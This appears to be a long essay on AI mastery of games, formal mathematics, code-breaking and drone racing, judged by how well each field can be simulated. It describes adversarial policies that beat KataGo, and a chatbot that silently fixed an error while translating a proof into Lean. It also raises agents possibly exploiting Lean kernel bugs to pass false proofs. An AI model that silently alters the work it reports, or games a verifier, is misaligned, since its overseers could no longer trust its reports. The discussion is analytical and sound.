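$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\pi'} V(\pi,\pi')$$

Here $V(\pi,\pi')$ is the policy's average result against opponent $\pi'$, and $v^*$ is the average result that perfect play guarantees. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues published a strategy for two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes whose exploitability is below a thousandth of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. A lifetime of play would be too short to detect a loss that small. Their method also used self-play, but each round of training went through every decision in the game, more than $10^{13}$ of them after merging equivalent ones, and the guarantee depends on that full coverage.

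Superhuman programs have no such guarantee, and they do make mistakes. Stockfish 19, a 2026 release of the chess program, gained up to 44 rating points over version 18, which corresponds to scoring about 56% against it. In these tests, the programs play pairs of games, swapping colours. A perfect player would never lose a pair, since it would do at least as well with each colour as its opponent did. Version 19 wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses, but both versions lose some, so neither plays perfectly, although both are far stronger than any human.

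### Hidden information

In Go, the best move is the one that leads to the best position. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose there is 100 in the pot and a player is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The player can bet 100, and the opponent must then call or fold. Calling risks 100 to win 200, so it breaks even when a third of the bets are bluffs. The player should therefore always bet the good hand and bet the worthless one half the time. The opponent would fold every time if the player never bluffed, and call every time if the player always did.

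This also makes self-play unstable when each copy switches to the best response to the other's current strategy. If one copy never bluffs, the other learns to always fold. The first then always bluffs, the second always calls, and the first goes back to never bluffing. More practice doesn't necessarily improve play, even though the rules are as exact as in Go.

Poker programs overcame this problem first. Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 at two-player Texas hold'em with unrestricted bets. Noam Brown, one of Libratus's developers, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that people said they "literally did not believe" anyone could beat top humans by such a margin. Libratus sometimes bet everything it had on a pot of 100 or 200 dollars, a tactic top players had ignored because they associated it with bad players. But the methods behind such programs keep track of every hand a player could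 hold, and Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands.

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements at over $10^{33}$, too many for the poker methods. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind system that used no search and learned by a form of self-play designed to converge instead of cycling. It reached human-expert level, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third among players on the Gravon games site. The best humans were still ahead, although Sokota and colleagues say the system cost millions of dollars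 in computing.

Sokota and colleagues' own system, Ataraxos, then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training took a week on 16 graphics processors, used 163 million games and cost a few thousand dollars. DeepNash had used about 30 times as many games, at 500 times the computing cost. To stop play from cycling, the training penalised policies that strayed too far from random play and limited the size of each policy change. Both the penalty and the changes became smaller as training went on. Ataraxos also brought back search. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out its candidate moves against many such predictions, taking about 1.3 seconds per move.

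Stratego's rules are exact and did not change, so simulator accuracy cannot explain why AI fell short in 2022 and succeeded in 2025. Better learning methods explain much of the difference. Simulator speed also mattered, and the 2025 team wrote a new simulator designed for about ten million moves per second. Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems with "fast, accurate simulators", which is close to premise 3. But an exact simulator was not enough with the methods of 2022, and premise 3 does not cover how long a better method will take to arrive.

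AI has since outplayed top humans at other games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports superhuman play at a form of chess in which players see only part of the board. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

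### Games AI has not clearly won

Sokota and colleagues suggest that Stratego may have been the only classical game in which people still beat well-funded AI. In most of the remaining doubtful cases, nobody has run a convincing test. Their own records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game for three, come from comparisons with other programs, not top humans. AI has beaten professionals at poker with several players, but *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) points out that most players fold early and leave two to play for the pot. It is unclear how well these programs would do if everyone stayed in. In the video game StarCraft II, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019, still short of the top professionals.

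Games with partners or several opponents also pose a problem that better simulators of the rules won't solve. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy is safe against any opponent. With three players or a partner, the best move depends on what the others tend to do, which the rules don't specify. In Hanabi, two copies of a program can develop private signals that no human partner would understand. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in ordinary language before moving, so a full simulator would have to simulate people.

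In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. He lost the first game badly, then won by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo made up only about 12 points of the handicap in the second game and about 6 in the third. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), a Korean report, describes how Shin won by avoiding fights. Three games are little evidence, but they suggest that KataGo's lead over the best human, at that speed, is about two stones or a little less. Shin's wins did not depend on a trick, unlike KataGo's earlier, much more lopsided defeats.

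### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an agent solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could only make legal moves, and its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

The resulting attacker won over 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human in normal play. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until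 a move or so before it loses the ring.

If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and the players swap colours, perfect play scores at least 0.5 on average. KataGo scored less than 0.03 against this attacker, so its exploitability was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. By this measure, it was almost as exploitable as a program that loses every game, even though it was better than any professional in ordinary play.

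Self-play had probably missed the weakness because both players shared it. If neither copy detects that a ring is in danger, neither attacks it, so the mistake never loses a game and training never corrects it. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on perfect play, but they also cover positions that two similar players might not reach. Human players hadn't found the weakness either, although many had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019. Niemeijer's failure to find a flaw in Ataraxos over 20 games is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

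A top-ranked online KataGo program was not superhuman against a human who knew the attack. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won over 90% of his games against the program without computer help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with dangerous rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others by training new attackers against each. The second repair alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

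| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Giving KataGo a chance to sacrifice two stones needlessly | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
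| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 positions per move, and all the KataGo programs in the table searched well beyond that. The repairs made attacks harder. The long-ring attack won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the win rate of the first attack in the table fell to 27% at 65,536. But each network seems to have learned only about the particular rings in its training, while human players can learn to defend against all the rings in much the same way.

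The transformer result also makes the type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play against a single, near-identical opponent is a more likely one, although they can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks. KataGo has since adopted transformers, and in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That comparison isn't evidence about rings, because nobody in it was trying to set them up.

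Training against a wider range of attackers might still work. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so finding attacks with less computing would help most. A more accurate simulator wouldn't help, because KataGo already had a perfect one, and the attackers used the same rules to find its weakness. An exact simulator is correct for any position an agent reaches in training, but something else has to choose the positions. Human opponents rarely steer a game towards KataGo's worst positions, so self-play was enough to beat them until somebody trained an agent to look for those positions.

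## Mathematical proof and code-breaking

In mathematical proof and code-breaking, a computer can check an answer exactly, usually with little computation. No opponent can overturn a correct proof, so it can't have a weakness like KataGo's, which stayed hidden for years because beating people doesn't require perfect play. *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, a December 2025 issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, predicts that AI will beat humans at any task with clear enough success criteria. Within a year, AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Code-breaking has equally clear criteria, but the best known way to recover a random message from its 256-bit *hash*, a scrambled fingerprint of fixed length, is still to guess.

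### Lean as an environment

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a program can check every step. At each point Lean displays a *proof state*, made up of the facts available and the goals still to prove. The user, or an agent, types a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns the new proof state. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

Suppose the goal is to prove that the square of an odd number $n$ is odd, where "odd" means that $n = 2k+1$ for some whole number $k$. After a step that names this $k$, the goal becomes finding a whole number $m$ with $n^2 = 2m+1$. An agent that proposes $m = 2k^2+k$ gets stuck because the resulting equation is false (for $k=1$, it says 9 equals 7). If the agent goes back and proposes $m = 2k^2+2k$, both sides equal $4k^2+4k+1$ and Lean accepts the proof.

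Lean is both a simulator and a verifier, and an agent can return to any earlier state repeatedly. But Lean doesn't supply statements to prove, so a theorem-proving agent needs a stock of them, including some easy enough to prove at the start. Go requires no such stock because every game starts from the same empty board, and in self-play the opponent improves along with the agent.

### AlphaProof

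Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, adapted AlphaZero's method to Lean. To create practice problems, they had a language model translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions. This produced 80 million statements, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). A wrong translation does little harm here, because even if the model drops a condition from a problem, the result is usually still a true or false statement that the agent can practice on.

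During training, AlphaProof takes a statement and tries both to prove and to disprove it. A neural network suggests steps and estimates how many more the proof needs, and a tree search tries the promising ones in Lean. Some steps split a goal into several that must all be proved, so the search rates such a step by the hardest of them. Each step reduces the reward by one point, which favours short proofs. When Lean accepts a proof, the network trains on its steps, and AlphaProof can then prove some statements that were too hard before.

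For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it sees the problem. It generates many variants, such as special cases and slightly altered versions, and trains on them before returning to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem in the contest. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six problems. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. A wrong translation matters little in training, but here the system would have solved the wrong problem.

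### Mathematics in late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made publishable progress on about 9% of them. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

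About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn papers were not among them, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Lean catches mistakes such as sign errors. But the other papers had no Lean code, so the release doesn't show how much of the model's skill came from practice against an exact checker.

Larger results followed within weeks. The mathematician Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports one by Levent Alpöge (a mathematician at Anthropic), Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu. With heavy AI assistance, they proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, even with no outside force. They wrote the proof for human readers, and there is also a Lean version.

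On 20 November, Alpöge also released a proof, generated by an internal AI model, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Tao notes that the proof existed only as Lean code. Mathematicians could therefore be certain that the theorem was true before anyone could explain why, and Tao expected that people would need some time to work out the proof's strategy.

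The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. As of late November 2026, four of them were still open:

- whether P equals NP, which roughly asks whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve;
- the existence of a "mass gap" in the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics;
- the Hodge conjecture;
- the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

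In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the way many people say chess and Go have been. A checked proof is in one respect a stronger result than AlphaZero's superhuman play, because it settles its question permanently. But there are endless mathematical questions, and Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can decide all of them.

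### Whether the Lean statement is the right one

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Simulator accuracy in this field therefore depends on translating the mathematics correctly into Lean. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The example uses natural numbers instead, which include 0 in Lean, so the statement is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

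A statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, since it may have a valid proof. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that come with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, so Lean hasn't checked that result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. According to Xena, the company seems to have published before some of the translations were complete.

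Some statements are also very long. In November 2026, stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean took more than 10,000 lines of new code because Lean's main library, Mathlib, lacked the necessary definitions. One of OpenAI's withdrawn papers was about a special case of that conjecture.

The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked those for the most exotic groups. In Xena's view, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, making the theorem false and unprovable. But if the list included a spurious extra entry,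 the theorem would still be true and provable, but weaker than intended.

The Riemann hypothesis was a far easier case, because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's 17-million-line proof within a day, after confirming that the statement is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

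Alpöge's release also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions, and he wrote the statement of it himself. The statement is roughly that every zero of these functions with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause and shows that some of these functions have zeros with real part 0. The statement would therefore have been false if he had written "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0".

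### Fluids with and without an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity, and $f$ any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite after a finite time.

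If $f$ could be anything, the answer would trivially be yes, because one could write down any flow whose speed becomes infinite and define $f$ as whatever makes the two sides equal. That $f$ would normally become infinite too, so the hard part is keeping it smooth. Earlier constructions needed a rougher force, as Tao (2026) explains in a note on related equations. A Lean statement that left out the smoothness condition would have a short, valid proof that didn't solve the intended problem.

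| Outside force | Blowup |
|---|---|
| Anything | Trivial |
| Smooth | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| None | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November 2026 |

Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem allows a smooth force in a proof of blowup, so OpenAI's September result answers the problem as written. It left open whether a fluid can blow up without an external force, which is what many people took the problem to be about. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved, with heavy use of AI, that it can. Their theorem implies OpenAI's, because zero is a smooth force, but the reverse doesn't hold. Both proofs were verified in Lean, but Lean can't be used to determine which of the two questions was the important one.

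They computed an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. This limit on the simulation's error let them prove a theorem about that one flow from an inexact simulation.

### What else Lean leaves unchecked

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a flawed proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot corrected the error without mentioning it and returned a valid proof.

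Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September work. At one point the written proof limits the size of a function's first $m$ derivatives using $m+4$ derivatives of another function, while the Lean version uses $m+5$ and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, but a human expert can usually tell whether a particular statement is right.

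Lean checks every proof with a small central program, the kernel, and a bug there could make it accept a false proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs during 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. An agent with a hard theorem to prove might exploit a bug instead, as agents exploit errors in physics simulators, but Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent attempt this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers now encourage people to run each proof through several independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof of its own correctness. This is an unusually strong defence, because a false proof would have to get past every checker. Builders of physics simulators have nothing comparable, because there is no list of rules that defines what a correct simulator must do.

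Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeding only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even so, checking takes much less computation than finding the proof.

### Guessing a hash

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input into 256 bits (zeros and ones). Inverting it means finding an input that produces a given output. Its rules are public, a computer can run them in well under a millionth of a second, and checking a guess only requires computing its hash and comparing it with that output. Inverting SHA-256 is therefore an exhaustively simulable problem by the definition in the first section.

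Each guess has one chance in $2^{256}$ of producing a given hash, so finding a match takes about $1.2 \times 10^{77}$ guesses on average. All the world's Bitcoin miners together compute roughly $10^{21}$ hashes a second. At that speed the search would take

$$\frac{1.2\times10^{77}}{10^{21}} = 1.2\times10^{56}\ \text{seconds} \approx 4\times10^{48}\ \text{years}$$

The universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old. Making the hardware a million times faster would be equivalent to shortening the hash by 20 bits, from 256 to 236.

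A network can search the huge number of possibilities in Go or mathematical proof because what helps in one position or proof tends to help in others. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, and if a mathematician has 100 plausible steps at each point, there are $10^{40}$ possible proofs of 20 steps. With a hash, a developer can easily define a graded score, such as the number of output bits that match the target. But the designers of SHA-256 made sure that changing a single input bit changes about half the output bits, apparently at random, so an input one bit away from the right answer will match about 128 of the 256 output bits, the same as a random guess.

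About one random guess in 25,000 matches 160 bits or more. If an agent kept such a guess and tried small changes to it, the new guesses would match only 128 bits on average. So Wei's condition that the score should rank solutions by degree is not strict enough, because finding a high-scoring solution must also make it easier to find a better one.

AlphaProof's other advantage was a supply of easier problems, and a developer could create those here too. For example, matching only the first 20 bits takes about a million guesses. But the successful guesses have no known pattern that would help with the 21st bit, so each extra bit doubles the work. Bitcoin offers some evidence that the difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than a lack of effort. Miners earn money by finding inputs whose hashes start with enough zeros, and they still do it by guessing, even though a better method could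 make someone a fortune.

None of this proves that no shortcut exists. A proof that functions like this are hard to invert at every size would also show that P does not equal NP.

### The factoring records of September 2026

RSA, one of the most common encryption systems, relies on a problem with more structure. The public key includes the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. The largest one that anyone had factored by 2020 was 829 bits long.

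On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced a factor of the 862-bit number RSA-260. He could not have found it by trying primes at random until one divided the number, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* presumed before his method was known. There are about $10^{127}$ primes of the right length, so random guessing would take far longer than inverting a 256-bit hash.

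Factoring is feasible because partial results add up. Take 1649. The aim is to find two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by 1649. Dividing $41^2 = 1681$ by 1649 leaves 32, and dividing $43^2 = 1849$ leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is $6400 = 80^2$. Since $41 \times 43$ leaves 114, the numbers $114^2$ and $80^2$ leave the same remainder, so 1649 divides

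$$114^2 - 80^2 = (114-80)(114+80) = 34 \times 194$$

The largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, and $1649 = 17 \times 97$. The number field sieve, the fastest published method for factoring large numbers, uses a more elaborate version of this trick with billions of remainders. Each useful remainder brings the answer closer, and the computer can count how many more it needs, while a search for a hash has no similar way to measure progress.

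The Slovak report *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) credits Lu's record to graphics processors and AI agents. Sixteen days after Lu, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026). The run took ten days and about 30 processor-years, equivalent to some 1,100 processors working at once.

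In Weis's case, the AI did a programmer's job, and the sieve did the factoring. Because the AI didn't learn to factor by practising on smaller numbers, the record is evidence about AI as a software engineer but provides little evidence about whether unlimited practice leads to mastery.

The sieve's running time for a number $N$ grows roughly in proportion to

$$\exp\!\big(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\big)$$

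By this formula, a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as Weis's number. It would take about 900 processor-years, which a large company could afford. The 2,048-bit keys now in common use are $3.5 \times 10^{10}$ times as hard to factor as Weis's number, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question. Factoring one would take about $10^{12}$ processor-years, or a million years on a million processors.

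AI has also begun to improve the attacks themselves. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure.

### The complexity objection and its reply

Some writers have argued from such numbers that computational difficulty will sharply limit what AI can do. Complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, and for many important problems, every known exact method quickly becomes impractical as the problem gets larger. The technology writer Ramez Naam cites computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s. Naam argues that if most valuable problems are like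 this, even a much more intelligent machine could solve only slightly larger ones.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such limits rarely matter in practice, because the theorems usually concern exact answers to the worst cases. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard hard problem, yet programs have found the best route through 85,900 cities and a route through 1,904,711 places within 0.05% of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, as warehouses do by painting lines on the floor for robots to follow. Better code and more hardware help too, and a small advantage can be enough to win a race or a market.

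Gwern also notes that AI mastered Go even though the game is hard in the complexity theorists' sense. Similarly, no program can decide every mathematical statement, but AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

The reply is strong where a nearly optimal answer is almost as valuable as the best one, or where the cases people care about are easier than the worst ones. Neither is true of inverting a hash. An input that is almost right is worthless, and as far as anyone knows, a randomly chosen 256-bit secret is as hard to recover as any other. Extra computing power doesn't help enough either. A quantum computer could in principle reduce the number of steps to its square root, but even if it ran those steps as fast as today's Bitcoin network computes hashes, it would need about 11 billion years.

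Finding a particular password from its hash can be much easier than inverting the hash function in general. An attacker who has the SHA-256 hash of a password of eight lower-case letters needs to try only $26^8$ possibilities, or about 209 billion, which a good graphics card can do in under a minute. Gwern argues that attackers usually avoid the mathematical problem, for instance by stealing keys or exploiting software bugs, so the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

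RSA lies between these cases, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he had heard from several sources that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a fast factoring method for ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces the rumour to six AI-generated papers from Google. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, said these papers only prove how long the existing sieve takes, without the unproven assumptions that earlier estimates needed. As of 1 December, no one had publicly broken a 2,048-bit key. If AI breaks RSA, it will probably do so by discovering new mathematics, and a simulator that checks guesses is little help with that.

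## Drone racing and table tennis

Unlike Go or formal proof, drone racing and table tennis depend on physical details that a simulator can only approximate, such as the airflow around a propeller or the rubber on a racket. In both sports, researchers trained agents in simulators that were partly wrong, corrected the simulators with real measurements, and then had the agents compete against champions and professionals.

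### Swift

In drone racing, a pilot wears a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera and steers the drone through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 km/h or more. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone with the same weight, shape and propulsion as its human rivals' drones. To win a race, a drone had to be the first to complete three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates.

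Swift's perception system combines camera images with readings from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, to estimate the drone's position, speed and tilt. The policy is a neural network with two layers of 128 units. It takes that estimate, the positions of the next gate's corners and its own previous command, and outputs the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes.

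The policy learned in a fairly detailed simulator. Each propeller's lift grew with the square of its speed, air resistance followed a formula fitted to real flights, and the battery's voltage depended on how much power the motors drew. The policy earned reward for approaching the next gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and lost 5 points for crashing. Training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel and completed 100 million steps in 50 minutes on one workstation.

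### Swift's two residual models

Even so, a policy trained only in this simulator flew a real drone poorly. The real drone moved a little differently from the simulated one, and its perception system estimated its position inaccurately. Kaufmann and colleagues corrected both errors with residual models fitted to three real runs, about 50 seconds of flight in total. During these runs, external motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's true position, and the policy used these measurements instead of the drone's own faulty estimates.

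The first residual model corrects the drone's motion. It stores 800 to 1,000 recorded moments, each with the difference between the measured acceleration and the simulated one. For a new state $s$ and thrust command $c$, it finds the five most similar moments and averages their errors:

$$a(s,c) = a_{\text{sim}}(s,c) + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(a_i^{\text{real}} - a_i^{\text{sim}}\big)$$

Suppose the simulator predicts an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared out of a turn, but in the five most similar moments the real drone fell short of the prediction by 1.5 on average. The corrected simulator then uses 28.5.

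The perception errors differ from run to run even at the same point on the track, so an average would not work for them. At high speed the images blur and the position estimate gradually drifts. The second residual model therefore uses *Gaussian processes*, which are probability distributions over curves. Kaufmann and colleagues fitted nine of them, three each for position, velocity and tilt, so that likely curves resemble the recorded errors. In training, the simulator draws random error curves and adds them to the drone's true state, so the policy has to fly well despite drift it can't predict.

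The policy was trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. To check whether the corrections still held for the improved policy, Kaufmann and colleagues recorded it on the real track, fitted new residual models and trained again. The two policies' lap times in simulation differed by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round of corrections was enough on this track.

### What happened without the corrections

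Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift's method with three others in simulation: a policy trained with simplified physics and perfect sensing, a version of that policy trained with added domain randomization, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. Under the simplified conditions, every method completed the track, and the conventional controller was the fastest. With realistic aerodynamics or noisy sensing, none of the three alternatives could finish a lap. Swift's method succeeded in every setting, with slightly slower laps.

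This shows how fragile a policy can be when it is trained only in an idealized simulation, as premise 4 predicts. It is weaker evidence that Swift's method is better than the others, because the noise in the test came from the same residual model that Swift had trained on. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave the other methods that model too, those methods completed more of the track, but only Swift's was reliable.

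In the real races, Swift won 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, all champions who had practised on the track for a week. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. But a pilot only as good as its opponents would match or beat Swift's total of 15 wins in 25 races about one time in five, so the result shows that Swift was about as good as the champions but doesn't show that it was superhuman.

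Swift lost two races by being slower, four by hitting a gate and four by colliding with its opponent. Its policy received no information about the other drone, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, and more accurate flight physics would not have changed that.

### Abu Dhabi

Swift's corrections needed a hall with motion capture. The organizers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned motion capture and did not let teams measure the track precisely. Each autonomous drone had one camera and an inertial sensor. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology. The Delft drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, although neither drone recorded a finishing time in the final.

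The Delft team used wide domain randomization instead of residual models, varying most of the simulator's physical parameters by 40 or 50%. The policy, a network with only three layers of 64 units, sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained several versions, some more cautious than others, and named each after its fastest real-world time in seconds. For the simulated tests in this table, they varied the parameters by 30%.

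| Network | Average time, simulated | Average time, real | Runs finished, simulated | Runs finished, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 17.6 s | 16.6 s | 94% | 1 of 4 |
| M17 | 18.0 s | 17.3 s | 86% | 5 of 7 |
| M18 | 20.1 s | 18.8 s | 86% | 8 of 12 |
| M19 | 20.2 s | 19.6 s | 100% | 5 of 7 |
| M22 | 22.2 s | 22.0 s | 98% | 7 of 9 |
| M23 | 23.8 s | 23.7 s | 100% | 38 of 43 |

The simulator predicted every network's average time to within 7%, but it greatly underestimated crashes. Bahnam and colleagues attribute this to its inaccurate modeling of errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates. Some real failures had causes that would have been hard to foresee. In the sharpest turns, for example, acceleration and vibration together exceeded the 16 g that the inertial sensor could measure, and the position estimate went badly wrong.

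The team fixed this problem on the drone by having the software use the prediction of a physical model of the drone whenever the sensor's reading differed too much from it. M17 had finished two of four flights before this change and finished all three afterwards. The sample is small, but the fix illustrates an alternative to simulating a fault, which is to stop it from reaching the policy.

At the next contest in Abu Dhabi, in January 2026, the world champion Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from the team TII Racing 5–4 in a best-of-nine final. Kim won the last race after the drone clipped a gate, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones*. The best autonomous drones, with one camera and no outside help, were roughly equal to the best human pilots.

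### Several drones at once

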